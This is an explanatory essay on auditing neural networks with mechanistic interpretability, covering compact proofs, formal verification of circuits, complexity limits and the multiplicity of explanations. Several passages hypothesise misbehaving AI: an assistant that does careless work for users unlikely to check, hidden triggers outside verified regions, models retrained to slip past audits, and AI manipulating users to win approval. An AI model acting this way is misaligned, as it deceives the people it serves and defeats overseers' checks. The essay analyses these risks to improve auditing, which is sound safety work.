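Only a proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used mechanistic accounts to shorten such proofs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP layers, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Running a model on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences proves its accuracy, which averaged 99.92 per cent. This exhaustive check takes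 about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and each additional number in the sequence multiplies that count by 64 or more.

The account of these models is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If the largest number is 50 and the other three are all 45, then 50 gets about 99 per cent of the attention. If the others are all 49, it gets only about 53 per cent, so the hardest cases are those where the other numbers are close to the largest. The model also has a path from the last number to the output that bypasses the head, but it has little effect.

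The first shortcut uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. In the sequence 12, 50, 31, 7, the model could go wrong if 12 and 31 drew too much attention away from 50. But a mixture of 12 and 31 can't do more harm than the worse of the two would do if it filled both positions. So it is enough to check sequences that contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. Here, these include 12, 50, 12, 7 and 31, 50, 31, 7. If the model gets all of these simpler sequences right, it must get the original right too.

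There are 87,360 ways to choose a largest number, a last number and a smaller third one, with only a few cases to check for each. The researchers can also calculate the effect of each number once and reuse it, instead of running the whole model every time. This proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly 4 million times fewer than checking every sequence would take, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.31 per cent.

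To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues avoid checking every combination of three numbers. They find the worst case for one part of the model and the worst case for another, then add them. The sum can be too pessimistic because the two worst cases may never occur together. Suppose one part contributes 5 when the largest number is 20 and 1 when it is 40, while a second part contributes between 1 and 1.2 when the largest number is 20 and between 5 and 5.2 when it is 40. The true minimum is 6, but adding the separate minimums gives 1 + 1 = 2.

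A better method moves the average of the second part, 1.1 or 5.1, into the first part. The first part is then 6.1 in both cases, and the second varies by at most 0.1 either way, so the bound is 6.1 − 0.1 = 6. The method works because the researchers know that the second part depends mostly on the largest number. In the real proofs, it raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent.

| How the proof handles the inputs | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
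| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs the model on every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Checks sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Adds separate worst cases, with the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Adds separate worst cases, without the trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Approximates both the attention and the direct path more coarsely | 2²¹ | 28.3% | 2¹³ |

The last column gives how many values would still be needed to describe the model's behaviour if everything the proof takes from the account were correct. Shorter proofs generally leave fewer of these values, so they seem to need more understanding. But they also give weaker guarantees, because the understanding isn't perfectly accurate.

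### Why small errors add up

Much of the lost accuracy comes from parts of the model that look like noise. If researchers have no account of how small errors combine, the proof has to allow for the worst possible combination. Suppose 1,000 units each raise or lower the score of the right answer by 0.01. The total change is typically about 0.3 if the directions are unrelated, but it would be 10 if every unit pushed in the same direction. If the right answer leads by 1 point before these changes, the model will almost always be right when the directions are unrelated, but a proof that allows for a change of 10 can't guarantee that it will be.

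Gross and colleagues ran into this in the attention calculation, which multiplies several matrices together. The product is very close to a simple pattern, with one component about 600 times as strong as the next. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They could avoid this by multiplying out the matrices, but that is the computation they were trying to save. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up across a network's layers. If so, the problem will get worse in deeper models.

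### What the proofs guarantee

None of these proofs shows that a model is right on every input. A bound of 95.31 per cent allows errors on up to about 787,000 sequences, although the models get only about 13,400 wrong. In a case this small, an auditor could find the actual errors by running the model on each sequence that the proof doesn't cover.

The proofs are robust to training in Hubinger's sense. The theorem behind each one applies to every setting of the weights, including models that work nothing like the account. If the account is wrong, the proven lower bound on accuracy will be low, but the real accuracy still can't fall below it. A developer could therefore train a model to raise the bound without any risk of Goodharting it. This is the clearest case in which understanding a model produces a score that training can't game. However, a proof requires an exact definition of the property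 being measured, and there is still no such definition of harm.

Later work has extended the method. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents it as a general test of explanations, in which a verifier program takes the model's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. A more precise explanation should give a tighter bound. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that researchers proved useful bounds for models trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) and related problems in group theory, and that more detailed explanations gave tighter bounds. Proofs for larger models are difficult mainly because people have to write the proofs by hand.

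### Circuits with guarantees for a region of inputs

Automatic verifiers avoid that obstacle but usually cover only part of the input space. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used one to find circuits in small image classifiers. They joined the full model and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input, then used the verifier to try to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount. A successful proof covers the infinite set of images within a small distance of a chosen one. The search started with the whole model and removed one component at a time, keeping each change only if the proof still succeeded.

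They compared these circuits with ones the same search found by testing sample images. On four standard image tasks, only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of the sampled circuits stayed faithful throughout the region, compared with all of the verified ones. The verified circuits were only slightly larger, averaging about 19 components instead of 16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. But each one took about 50 minutes to find, while sampling took a quarter of a second.

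Hadad and colleagues also tested whether a circuit's faithfulness depends on the values that researchers substitute for the ablated parts. Circuits found by setting those parts to zero or to their averages stayed faithful in only 33 to 63 per cent of cases when checked across the full range of values the parts could take.

The guarantees are weaker for language models. Ladner and Althoff define a region around each word that includes its synonyms, and bound how far a replacement network's output can differ from the original layer's within that region. In GPT-2, the bound was fairly small in the first layers and grew in later ones. Attacks also found larger real errors in the later layers, so overestimation by the verifier doesn't fully explain the growth. Retraining the sparse autoencoder at layer 6 with the verifier in the training loop cut the bound by about 90 per cent, but Ladner and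 Althoff could still prove that only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features would survive a rewording.

Their method also can't yet follow a region through the whole model. They have to build a new region at each layer from observed activations, so the results don't combine into a guarantee from prompt to output. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has the similar aim of extending findings about one input to a bounded neighbourhood around it, and it has similar difficulties. The gap between its certified and sampled figures grows with network size and reaches 30.2 percentage points in an early layer of GPT-2.

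A local proof covers every input in a region around a known one, so it can rule out failures there that sampling would miss. But the auditor has to choose the region, and a hidden trigger may be far outside it. For example, a proof about every rewording of a harmless question doesn't cover a prompt with an unusual date or a secret phrase unless someone includes such prompts in the region.

### Why the general problem is hard

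A small network shows why checking every input can be difficult. It reads two bits, p and q, and three units test whether the input breaks any of three rules, which are "p or q", "q or not p" and "not q". With [x]₊ again replacing negative values with zero, the units compute

[1 − p − q]₊, [p − q]₊ and [q]₊

and each gives 1 if the input breaks its rule and 0 otherwise. The network outputs 1 only if all three units are zero. The first two rules together require q to be 1, and the third forbids it, so the output is always zero. The account "this network always outputs zero" is correct, and confirming it takes four runs.

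Anyone can build the same kind of network for 300 bits and a thousand rules. To check whether it always outputs zero, an auditor has to find out whether any input satisfies all the rules. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. A method that solved every case quickly could therefore be used to solve thousands of other problems quickly, and most experts believe no such method exists.

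*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that many versions of the task of finding circuits in multilayer perceptrons are NP-hard, including some that ask only for a circuit that matches the model on one input. Finding a small circuit that matches on every input can be harder still, because checking even one candidate is already hard. Restricting features such as the network's depth often doesn't help, and in many cases neither does accepting an approximate answer.

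Some modest goals are easy, such as finding a circuit with at least one component that it can't do without. Researchers can put all of the network's components in a fixed order. The full network works and the empty one doesn't, so they can test the first half, then add or remove a quarter, and keep halving until adding a single component makes the circuit work. For a million components, this takes only about 20 tests. However, the circuit may include many components that it doesn't need, and each test is quick only if it uses a few inputs, since testing a circuit on every input is the hard problem again.

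These results are about the worst case. If the usual assumptions of complexity theory are correct, every general method will be slow on some networks, but training might never produce those networks. Hadad and colleagues have to solve another NP-complete problem to find the smallest possible circuits, and they note that modern solvers often handle it efficiently in practice. The models that find the largest number had enough structure to reduce the computation needed for a proof by a factor of 4 million. So worst-case hardness doesn't rule out complete accounts of trained networks, but anyone who expects to find them needs a reason to think that trained networks are easier than the worst case.

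Selection pressure could weaken that reason. If a developer counts a verifier timeout as a pass, training will favour models that are hard to verify. Counting timeouts as failures will instead favour models that are easy to verify, though somewhat less capable. That policy is safer, but no current verifier can handle a large language model, so every such model would fail today.

### What an auditor can afford between sampling and proof

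Random tests can put an upper bound on how often an account fails. If the account fails on a fraction f of inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss the failures is (1 − f)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent sure that the account fails on fewer than 1 input in 100, an auditor needs 299 tests without a failure. To be equally sure that it fails on fewer than 1 in a million, the auditor needs about 3 million.

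In their work on worst cases, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derive a version that doesn't require a perfect record. An auditor who wants an upper limit on the error for 99 per cent of inputs, with 95 per cent confidence, can run 1,049 random tests and set the limit at the error that 99.5 per cent of them stay below. For 99.9 per cent of inputs and 99.9 per cent confidence, the number of tests is 31,236. Running that many takes little compute for most models. But the percentages refer to the distribution the auditor samples from, and somebody trying to trigger bad behaviour won't choose prompts at random.

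A directed search for bad inputs is better suited to that threat, and each failure it finds can help researchers repair the account. When it finds nothing, the auditor learns little unless there is also a proven limit on the error. Ladner and Althoff combine the two, using attacks to find a lower bound on the worst-case error and verification to prove an upper bound. The auditor needs both bounds to measure how much remains unknown, which is the gap between them.

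Another option is to give up certainty and replace worst-case assumptions about unexplained errors with heuristic guarantees for typical cases, as Gross and colleagues suggest. This is close to what ARC wants from its estimates. Heuristic guarantees would avoid the false alarm in the example with 1,000 small errors, but they would lose the assurance that a wrong account can only weaken the bound, because the errors could still add up in the same direction.

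Developers can also change the model instead of the method. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, turns claims about circuits, such as whether a circuit needs a particular connection, into statements that an automatic solver can check within set bounds. This worked directly on small circuits for closing quotation marks and matching brackets. For a model the size of GPT-2, Somani removed a standard component that rescales activations, which raised the loss by only 0.0087, and replaced attention heads with short programs. A quotation-mark circuit built this way passed the check with three connections. A bracket circuit extracted from the model, however, was exact only if it included all 144 attention heads. Somani concludes that developers working at this scale must build the circuits they want to verify.

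## Whether a benign-looking account must describe a benign computation

The third premise of the four-step argument is that the account contains no harmful mechanism, and somebody has to read the account to establish this. An auditor usually has only the one account that researchers found and tested. If a different account would have passed the same tests, the auditor may be reading the wrong one.

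### Thousands of accounts for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the accounts that pass standard tests, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

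They first looked for circuits by running every possible part of the network by itself, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on the validation data. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value always matched the neuron's activity. Each circuit had about 536 consistent sets of labels on average, for a total of 45,543 accounts.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and looking for neurons that could correspond to each gate. To test a match, they gave a gate the value it would have on another input, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. This test resembles the swaps in causal scrubbing. Both algorithms had mappings that passed perfectly, 159 in total.

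An invented network shows how one neuron can have two labels. It takes bits a and b, computes u = a + b and v = 2 − a − b, and outputs the smaller of the two. The output is 1 when exactly one bit is 1, and 0 otherwise. One researcher labels u "OR" because it is positive when at least one bit is 1, and v "NAND" because it is positive when at least one bit is 0. On this reading, the output is 1 when both units are positive. Another researcher labels u "AND" because it reaches 2 only when both bits are 1, and v "NOR" because it reaches 2 only when both are 0. On this reading, the output is 1 when neither unit reaches 2. Both accounts give the correct output for all four inputs.

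Both are also coarse, since they reduce three possible values of u to two. A mechanistic account has to predict the activations, so it would have to include u = a + b, and the choice of label would no longer matter. The circuits that Méloux and colleagues counted also omit parts of the network, which a complete account can't do. Two complete accounts of the same network both predict its real output on every input, so they can't differ on whether some input leads to a harmful output. Non-uniqueness is therefore a much bigger problem for the accounts researchers have than for the four-step argument.

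The number of accounts rises quickly as networks grow. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit-based account. These are undercounts because the researchers skipped the denser circuits and never matched a gate to more than one neuron when labelling circuits. But they also counted the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible accounts, and an auditor who only wants to know what the network does could ignore many of those differences.

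The researchers also tried a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. They could search only its last few small layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

To match an algorithm to a network, researchers need a rule for reading the algorithm's variables from the activations. The strictest rules give each variable its own neurons. Most researchers allow linear rules, which can read a variable from a weighted sum of many neurons' activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the rule can be any reversible function of a layer's activations.

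They prove that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer retains enough information to identify the input exactly.
- For each layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
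- The network gets the task right.

Suppose an algorithm has a variable V that the network never computes. The activations identify the input, so the rule can compute V from them. When researchers change V, the rule can set the activations to values that make the later layers produce the output the algorithm predicts. The algorithm then passes every swap, but only because the rule computes V.

This also happened in experiments. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on sentences like the earlier one in which John gives Mary a drink. Their algorithm records the order in which the two names appear and uses it to pick the right one. With a flexible enough rule, the algorithm matched untrained models on 100 per cent of swaps, even though those models had random weights and couldn't do the task.

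With a linear rule, the match in the 410-million-parameter model became nearly perfect only at the end of training, roughly following the model's own performance. This seems a good reason to prefer linear rules, though Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify the preference formally. Linear rules sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also learn some of the task. Other research suggests that models store some concepts non-linearly, and a linear rule could miss those.

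The theorem guarantees only that a suitable rule exists, not that researchers could learn it from limited data. The flexible rule did badly on test sentences with names that the researchers had not used to fit it. Testing on new cases can therefore expose some false matches.

Under the fifth assumption, the algorithm and the network give the same outputs on the inputs in question. This helps an auditor most when those are all possible inputs, because a network that does harm on any of them can then match only algorithms that do the same harm. If only the test inputs are covered, a harmful network can still match an algorithm that has no harmful step. An auditor also has to compare ordinary outputs, because the untrained models passed the swap test even though their ordinary outputs were wrong.

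### Clock and pizza

Modular addition is the standard example of a task that networks can perform in more than one way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. In the networks they studied most closely, training had arranged the numbers around circles, like the hours on a clock.

On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 gives 1. The *clock* algorithm adds the angles. Ten o'clock is at 300° and three o'clock is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of one o'clock. The *pizza* algorithm finds the point halfway between 10 and 3, which lies inside the circle in the direction of 15°. Doubling that angle also gives 30°. All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to find which slice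 of the pizza contains the midpoint.

The pizza algorithm has a weakness. The midpoint of 12 and 1 is at 97 per cent of the distance from the centre to the edge, but the midpoint of 10 and 3 is at only 26 per cent, so its direction is harder to read. For 1 and 7, which are opposite each other, the midpoint is exactly at the centre. So is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. The scores that the two algorithms give a possible answer c differ by one factor:

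clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

where w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. The extra factor is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings.

Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one that always gives both numbers equal attention. Both were 100 per cent accurate. In the equal-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the clock formula about 75 per cent. When the researchers kept only three circles, the equal-attention network's accuracy fell to 91.4 per cent, while the standard network's stayed at 100. An auditor with the wrong account would have predicted every output correctly but mispredicted the effect of removing the other circles.

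However, in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue that both networks use the same algorithm. They downloaded the two trained models and analysed together all the neurons that share a circle. In both models, two directions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation among the inputs to these neurons, and the values formed the filled disc of the pizza algorithm. They also prove that the clock representation can't arise under certain symmetry conditions, which trained networks seem to satisfy. They conclude that the clock representation is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

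Part of the disagreement is about the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) accepts that the two networks differ in their details, but reports that both follow one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Researchers were still disagreeing about how these networks work more than two years after the first paper, even though the networks have only one layer and 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, few enough for anyone to list every output.

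Other evidence of different mechanisms doesn't depend on how researchers name the algorithms. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks, all of which tracked perfectly whether a sequence of bits contained an odd number of 1s. The smallest set that reliably carried this information had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one.

### Selecting the account instead of the model

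If a harmful model has several accounts that pass the tests, only one of them has to look harmless for the model to pass the audit. Suppose researchers analyse such a model with various settings of their tools, and each independent attempt has a 5 per cent chance of producing an account that passes but omits the harm. After 20 attempts, the chance of at least one such account is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The researchers might choose it without being dishonest, simply because it seems clearest.

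*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that researchers make when analysing a circuit and traced the effects through to the statement a company might file with a regulator. The resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so they can't all be different descriptions of the same mechanism.

Retraining can have a similar effect even if the researchers never change their settings. Suppose an audit always uses the shortest account that passes the tests. A harmful model has an accurate account with 30 connections and a misleading one with 32. The auditor reads the accurate account and rejects the model. The developer then retrains the model, which spreads the harmful mechanism over three more connections. The accurate account now has 33 connections, so the auditor gets the misleading one and approves the model. The model is as harmful as before, and neither account's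 accuracy has changed.

An auditor could reverse this incentive by rejecting a model if *any* account that passes the tests contains a harmful mechanism. This would have no downside if the accounts were complete, because they would all match. But it could cause many false alarms with partial accounts, since a few of 45,543 accounts may look suspicious by chance. The auditor would also have to find all the accounts, which has been practical only for very small networks.

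### How far stricter tests shrink the set

One reply is that researchers can rule out most of the alternatives by demanding simpler accounts and running stricter tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains when each remedy should help. Its title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The paper argues that interpretability methods can similarly find plausible explanations even in random networks.

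If many explanations fit the same data, limiting the kinds of explanation researchers may use can help. But if the network itself has several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour, a simpler explanation may omit some of them, so researchers need more targeted interventions. The paper also recommends running each method on a network with random weights. This comparison would have exposed the flexible rules of Sutter and colleagues.

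In the XOR experiments, Méloux and colleagues could not single out one account by choosing the sparsest. They ask why anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation just because it has one more node. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of accounts, but the reduction stopped being statistically significant after four gates.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be equally faithful to the same task. The proof relies on the number of possible circuits growing much faster than the number of components. For example, 40 components have about 1.1 trillion subsets. If each subset gives the right answer a score between 0 and 100, and differences of less than 0.1 never matter, there are only about 1,000 distinguishable scores. On average, more than a billion subsets share each score.

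The same calculation shows why stricter tests help. With five test inputs instead of one, there are 1,000⁵ = 10¹⁵ possible combinations of scores, or about 900 for every subset. Counting alone no longer guarantees that at least two subsets will agree, though some still might, especially if the five inputs are similar. A network with more components has more subsets, so it needs more tests to remove the guarantee.

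Results from real language models are mixed. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests that the problem persists in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It leaves open whether circuits built from learned features, like those in Anthropic's circuit tracing, have the same problem. So researchers can shrink the set of accounts, but these results don't show that they can reduce it to one for a language model.

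### What a reader can miss

An auditor with a correct account could still misread it. As Michael Winer of ARC warned, individually harmless components can produce deception together, so reading an account one step at a time is not enough.

Suppose that, according to a complete account, a coding assistant estimates the chance that somebody will check its work, estimates how much effort a careful answer would take, and multiplies the two to decide how much effort to make. None of these steps sounds dangerous, and a good assistant might use either estimate for something else, such as deciding how much to explain. But on a task that needs 10 hours of work, this assistant will do 9 hours for a user who is 90 per cent likely to check and 1 hour for a user who is 10 per cent likely to check, so it does careless work for people who are unlikely to notice.

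In a long account, these steps could be thousands of pages apart. Even a very careful reader who misjudges only 1 in 10,000 statements will make about 100 mistakes in an account of a million statements. A second reader would catch most of these only if its errors were largely independent of the first one's, as with the two probes described earlier.

Shared errors are a particular concern when the readers are AI systems, because two copies of one language model will make many of the same mistakes, and different models trained on similar text may too.

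Automated readers already make mistakes on easier tasks. In experiments by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, many of the descriptions that a language model wrote for single weights fitted the original text but not new samples. Judging whether a whole mechanism is harmful is probably harder.

Developers could measure a reader's reliability by hiding known harmful mechanisms in accounts and counting how many the reader finds. They could also audit the reader itself, but then somebody would have to read the account of the reader. The first method is more practical, though its results apply mainly to the kinds of harm that developers think to hide, and training may produce other kinds.

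### What counts as benign

Even someone who could interpret a model without error would need to know what to look for. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, Evan Hubinger writes that tools robust to training would be sufficient for problems other than deception only "so long as we know what sort of mechanistic properties to ask for". Developers would still have to decide what kind of model they want, even with the tools he calls "the holy grail".

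Hubinger expects this to be easier than building the tools, because researchers have already described some kinds of model that seem quite safe, such as one that directly translates what it knows into terms people understand. When bad behaviour is hard to detect, he suggests checking for a precursor instead, such as long-term planning in the case of deception. This works only if a model can't deceive without the precursor. Hubinger points out that a model that plans only for the short term could cooperate with future versions of itself and end up acting much like a long-term planner. An auditor could therefore be wrong to approve a model even if the account correctly shows that it never plans far ahead.

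Harm can also depend on facts about the world that the account doesn't contain. Winer mentions chemicals that make refrigerators work better but damage the ozone layer. If a model has information about the damage and recommends the chemicals anyway, a complete account includes that information, and an auditor has some chance of noticing it. But if the model lacks that information and the auditor is also unaware of the damage, as everyone was when manufacturers first adopted such chemicals, nothing in the account will look wrong. An auditor could use a complete account to identify and reject any model that recommends these chemicals, but only after someone had discovered that they were harmful.

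Models that are each reasonable alone can also cause problems when they interact. Suppose two online shops sell the same book and each uses a model to set its price. One model charges 1.25 times its competitor's price because its shop has better reviews. The other charges 0.99 times its competitor's price to be slightly cheaper. A complete account of either model is a single multiplication, and both rules are reasonable. Together, they raise the price by about 24 per cent every time both shops update, so a £20 book costs nearly £12,000 after 30 rounds. To predict this, an auditor needs accounts of both models and has to know that each responds to the other.

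If a model keeps learning after deployment, each update could change the mechanism, even without an obvious change in behaviour. *Same behavior, different mechanism* reports that in one language model, the smallest set of attention heads that carried the information for a task grew from two to three and then shrank back to two during the second half of training. An auditor would need a new account after each update, or a proof that no update could introduce a harmful mechanism.

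ARC faces the same problem with the scoring function that its plan still lacks. Winer notes that people have tried for years, perhaps millennia, to write rules that capture morality, and that no short set does it well. He thinks the best current plans have the model defer partly to what its user will want in the future and partly to its own guess about what an idealised version of that user would want. He prefers a modest version, in which an AI helps people stay safe and learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to their future selves.

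This creates another way to game the score. An AI that wants its user's later approval can improve the user's situation or influence the user to judge it favourably. A complete account could show which of these the AI does, but the auditor would need a way to tell legitimate help from manipulation, for instance when the AI changes someone's mind with accurate but selective information. Winer considers this a real technical problem and suspects that ARC's tools could train a model towards a suitable target if they work at all. He doesn't expect ARC to be able to test such techniques for years.
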